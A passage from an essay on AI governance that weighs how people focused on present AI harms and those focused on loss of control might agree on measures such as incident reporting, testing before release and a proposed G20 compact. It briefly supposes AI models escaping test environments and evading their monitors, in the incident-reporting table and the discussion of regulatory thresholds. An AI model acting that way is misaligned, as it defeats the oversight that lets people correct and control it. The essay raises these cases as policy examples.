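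Burnham's response, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would have four parts: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Only the first is mainly about loss of control. A regulator could apply the others to a biased welfare system as easily as to a frontier model.

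A cyberattack may explain the timing better than the institute's letter. The previous week, an attack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the six months before. The government thought the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not finished their work. Burnham used both a present harm and a future danger in the same appearance to argue for more control over AI. Neither the attack nor the letter of 30 November can have caused the additional £120 million for the institute, which came on 24 October.

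The G20 offers a clearer test than the earlier cases because the frame is on record before the decision. Burnham wants an agreement before the leaders' summit in November 2027. New duties on human control would depart from the non-binding, American-backed framework that G20 members endorsed in 2026, which favours light regulation and no new regulatory agencies. If governments accept such duties, researchers can look for the British argument in their consultations and compare its influence with that of any further attacks. If they accept only the parts on incident reports and keeping AI from criminals, the attacks will be the better explanation.

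## Ways to govern without choosing a side

Governments could sign Burnham's proposed compact for the G20 for different reasons. One might fear losing control of advanced AI, while another might want developers to report the mistakes of welfare software. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people back the same measure without agreeing on why it is right. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed such agreements to help people who prioritise short-term concerns work with those who prioritise long-term ones on AI policy.

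### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

Stix and Maas set two conditions for striking a deal without resolving the underlying disagreement. The disagreement has to look intractable, either because no evidence will settle it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through. The practical problem both sides share also has to be urgent. If a year of research would settle the dispute, waiting might be better than striking a deal. Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions, but accept that others may contest this.

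Two sides can support the same measure because each only has to compare it with its own aims. Suppose a measure requires 10 units of money and political effort from each side. Campaigners against biased software expect 15 units of benefit from it, and researchers who fear loss of control expect 40. Both will support it, even if each group thinks the other's reasons are mistaken. If it required 20 units from each side, the campaigners would no longer support it. The best candidates are therefore measures that are useful to both sides and require fairly little money and effort.

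Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: norms on publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and limits on hidden manipulation. On manipulation, people with different concerns could vote for the same transparency law. Someone worried about present harms might want limits because companies already use surveillance to steer people's behaviour, while someone thinking about the distant future might fear that one generation will use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

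Some also use history to argue that a united community has more influence. In 2003 a public quarrel between the researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left nanotechnology with a reputation for irreconcilable division. By contrast, biologists and lawyers agreed shared standards for research on recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

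Three chosen cases can't show how often unity works, and the treaty also depended on the interests of the United States and the Soviet Union. But the missile case fits the proposal well because the scientists concentrated on what they wanted governments to do.

### A worked example: incident reporting

In November 2025, two groups of writers with opposed forecasts reached something close to an incompletely theorized agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of them had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. Their median forecasts for when AI could do virtually everything top humans can do ranged from 2030 to 2035. The other two, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

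All five endorsed independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and the rapid release of information about safety incidents. The *AI 2027* writers feared that a company might secretly build AI that rapidly improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that self-improvement would go so far, but still thought openness worthwhile. One of the group's joint forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, no longer holds, but the case for releasing incident information doesn't depend on it.

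The writers disagreed mainly about how AI will develop, not about whose suffering should come first. None of them had to draft a law, and legislators drafting one on mandatory incident reporting would have to settle many details. The table gives a judgement of what each side would probably want and how a legislature might satisfy both.

| Detail | Focus on short-term concerns | Focus on long-term concerns | Possible compromise |
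|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | A wrongful arrest, or a pattern of wrongly refused benefits | A model escaping a test environment, even if nobody is hurt | Two compulsory lists |
| Who reports | Employers, police and agencies that use AI, as well as developers | Mainly developers of the most capable models | Each organisation reports what it can observe |
| Who can read the reports | Everyone, including victims and their lawyers | Regulators first, because details could help attackers | A public summary with a confidential technical section |
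| What happens next | Correction and compensation | An investigation, and a halt to similar tests if necessary | Separate powers for each kind of incident |

Incident reports would give evidence to people who care about present harms. A man wrongly refused benefits may not know that software was involved, and a report could help his lawyer start building a case. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research showing that few AI incidents lead to compensation, and that any compensation usually comes under laws not written for AI, such as intellectual property law. For people who fear loss of control, a record of near misses might reveal a dangerous pattern before an irreversible failure.

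The agreement could still break down after the law passed. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, 980 about ordinary software and 20 about capable models evading controls, and has enough staff to investigate 100. If it chooses in proportion to the reports, it will investigate only two of the 20 about capable models. If it investigates all 20, it will have room for 80 of the other 980. The two sides would want the agency to divide its investigations differently.

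Stix and Maas recognise that agreements can be brittle in this way, since people who have not discussed their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. They also warn that agreeing quickly on one policy can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. For instance, a legislature that adopts incident reports might never discuss licences.

Stix and Maas worry most that the short-term and long-term communities will agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies, and one of their aims is for humans to keep meaningful agency alongside AI. Few people in either community would object to that aim, but they could disagree about every law meant to achieve it. Stix and Maas propose tying agreements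 to specific actions. For incident reporting, that means negotiating the definitions before announcing a consensus.

### Drawing a different line or sharing a problem

Baum proposes replacing the old factions with intellectualists, who build AI because the problem is interesting, and societalists, who build it to benefit society. Baum sides with the societalists, arguing that everyone has a responsibility to help society, and gives them three joint tasks: changing the norms of AI research, finding technical ways to make any AI more beneficial, and supporting policies that improve the effects of both present and future systems. Baum expects this work to often emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and policymakers are more interested in it.

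Baum's dividing line puts people with incompatible programmes on the same side. MIRI, DAIR and Marc Andreessen all claim to be acting for humanity's benefit, so all three could call themselves societalists. A company that builds AI mainly for money has no obvious place on either side. The proposal is more useful as advice about whom to persuade. A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher may each achieve more by winning over an engineer who has never thought about the effects of AI than by arguing with each other.

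Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a narrower aim. They distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems, and defend only bridging problems. Merging the communities may be impossible because they have different priorities and funders. It may also be undesirable, since separate groups can pursue ideas that a single group would abandon.

Ethics and safety researchers both question the validity of tests of AI models. Ethics researchers object that a test of what a model does cannot show how it affects people. In safety research, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. A shared standard for what a test can establish would help both fields, even if their members disagree about the risk of extinction.

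Safeguards can also interfere with one another. For example, some toxicity filters reduce fairness by disadvantaging speakers of African American English. Ghazi and colleagues proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to map these conflicts systematically and record who bears the harm.

There is little such work to build on. Of the 59 papers classed as bridging AI safety and AI ethics, none covered resistance to adversarial attacks, while about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did. Public oversight, including audits and incident reports, appeared in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but only one of the 21 from AI ethics.

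Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see such gaps as opportunities, but some may exist because the other field has little to add. A mixed team and two specialist teams could each examine the same toxicity filter for the same amount of time. If the mixed team found faults that both specialist teams missed, that would be good evidence for bridging the two fields.

### Pragmatism and harms that appear too late

Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, reject a different pair of extremes, which they call sociotechnical dogmatism and sociotechnical scepticism. Dogmatists see better technology as the answer to society's problems, while sceptics emphasise the harm technology does. Their alternative, sociotechnical pragmatism, is to judge an AI system together with the people and organisations that use it, by its consequences in a particular setting.

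An algorithm has to be compared with whatever would be used in its place. A city that refuses to let an algorithm allocate housing vouchers will probably use broad categories, which treat people with very different needs alike. Pragmatists would compare the errors of both methods before choosing.

They also accept that good aims can conflict. Suppose three hiring systems differ in accuracy and in the gap between their error rates for men and women:

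| System | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 points |
| B | 88% | 3 points |
| C | 87% | 6 points |

C is less accurate and less fair than B, so everyone can reject it on the evidence. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

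Oldenburg and Papyshev apply this approach to governance. They want officials to catalogue the harms AI causes, provide redress, try policies on a small scale and revise them based on the results. This suits measurable harms. Watson and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affected millions of Americans. Simulations suggested that correcting the bias would nearly triple the number of Black patients receiving care for chronic illnesses.

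Waiting for observed outcomes suits irreversible harms less well. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, objects to giving risks a low priority because they seem speculative or insufficiently immediate. The paper responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, but its objection applies equally to a government that waits in this way.

A clean record is weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. If a system has run *n* times without one, the highest risk per run, *p*, that is reasonably compatible with the record satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 safe runs, the risk could still be about 0.3 percent per run. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million safe runs, and a new model could make the old record irrelevant.

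Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that pragmatism allows for precaution and that worst-case scenarios can serve as hypotheses to test. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which estimates the probability of rare accidents and has updated its rules after real ones, such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that people survived those accidents and could learn from them, whereas an AI takeover might leave no second chance. They leave open whether the comparison holds.

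Pragmatism can handle such harms only if "observable outcomes" include warning signs as well as damage. A regulator could decide in advance that if a model evades its monitors in more than one in 100 tests, the developer must stop and fix it. But officials would have no record of past catastrophes to help them judge whether one in 100 is the right threshold. They would have to decide how much risk to tolerate before they had the evidence that pragmatists prefer, and people focused on short-term concerns are likely to disagree again with those focused on long-term concerns about how much is acceptable.

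### The case against bridging

When two sides cooperate, one can adopt the other's vocabulary without changing what it does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2022) describes "ethics-washing", in which companies adopt ethical language to defuse criticism and resist regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a similar danger when the two research fields share conferences and committees but avoid their disagreements. For example, a developer might publish a chapter on fairness but let only its bioweapons tests delay a release. One way to check for this is to ask whether any result in the fairness chapter could have delayed the release.

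Bridging can also conceal conflicts over money and values. If a foundation replaces two grants of £1 million with one joint grant of £1.5 million, the partners may praise their cooperation while the field loses £500,000 and the larger partner sets the agenda. Working on shared research problems is unlikely to end a dispute over grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding may be a main cause of open hostility, but they leave it out of their study.

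Responsibility can also become unclear when several bodies share a problem, because each may assume that another is dealing with it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, dropped bias from its remit with an assurance that other programmes would cover it. An agreement that names an agency, a budget and a deadline for each harm is harder to evade.

Open conflict can also be useful because it can show whose evidence officials treat as authoritative. It can widen the range of policies people consider, as Watson and colleagues say sceptical accounts of AI do. Green sees the central debate as being over what "ethics" means and who gets to define it, so an early consensus may simply favour whoever wrote the definition.

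Groups can support the same measure and still disagree about others. A civil rights group could campaign alongside AI safety researchers for incident reporting while opposing the researchers on licensing. But the group might soften its criticism to keep its partners, especially if they also pay for the campaign.

### Where the sides want opposite things

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are a harder case than incident reports. Many AI safety researchers want limits on the most capable ones because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot recall the copies, while many people concerned with power and inequality want the models to stay open. Kapoor and colleagues, quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, argue that open models protect users from "a reversal in corporate strategy". Varshney warns that access to AI may be "colonial" if it costs too much.

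Supporters and opponents of open models might both accept tests before release, or a staged release in which outside researchers get access first. If developers submit 100 models for testing and 95 show no dangerous capability by a standard both sides accept, only the other five remain in dispute. But someone still has to decide whether to publish the parameters of each of those five, and publication is irreversible. Giving universities and poorer countries cheap supervised access would meet some of the objections to keeping a model closed, though it would leave the developer in control.

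MIRI wants to halt the training of frontier models because it fears human extinction, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful technology. In principle, both could support stopping the same project. They would probably disagree about who should enforce the halt and when it should end. MIRI would want proof that the technology is safe, while DAIR would ask whether the affected communities want it.

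In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories could agree on starting such a ban but later disagree about ending it, if scientists were satisfied but public support remained weak.

A halt would also mean giving up far more than a reporting law would. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would lose useful products for very little benefit. The joint essay in Asterisk lists 11 points of agreement, and none is a slowdown. Eight months later, members of the *AI 2027* team called for one. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen wanted the development of superintelligence to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. The earlier agreement on incident information can still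 hold, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to slow down.

The groups could still trade votes, with one supporting a halt in return for help with a law on biased hiring. Each side would accept something it doesn't want, and the bargain would last only as long as both kept their promises. A less demanding measure, such as Amodei's waiting period, would probably need fewer such trades.

### From a dichotomy to specific questions

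Officials can often make progress by replacing a dichotomy with questions about a particular decision. One such decision arose over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its first draft would have made developers of the most powerful models assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, while the final version gives them more freedom to leave it out. In terms of the familiar dichotomy, long-term concerns beat short-term ones. Five questions give a more useful account of the dispute:

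1. What exactly has to be decided, and by whom? The drafters and the Commission had to decide whether every developer of such a model must test it for discrimination. They did not have to rank discrimination against human extinction.
2. What is the harm, in terms of capabilities, timing, certainty and severity? Present models can already discriminate, the effects are immediate, and the evidence that it happens is strong. The harm to an individual can be severe, but the total depends on how many organisations use the model.
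3. Who can prevent it? An employer can check its own hiring decisions, but only the developer can retrain the model. The EU's delayed rules on hiring software cover only the employer's side.
4. What would each option cost, and what would it displace? If 100 employers use the same model, one test by the developer could catch a fault that they would otherwise have to find separately. The test would also take up staff time that the developer could spend on testing for loss of control.
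5. What evidence would change the decision, and when will someone look at it? The Commission could collect employers' audits for a year. If most of the bias they found came from the underlying models, that would support making the developers' test compulsory. If it came from the way employers used them, the duty should stay with employers.

People with different priorities could still disagree about the fourth question, but they would be arguing about a quantity they can estimate. If a developer has 50 people testing its models and the discrimination test needs two of them, the test would take up 4 percent of the team's time.
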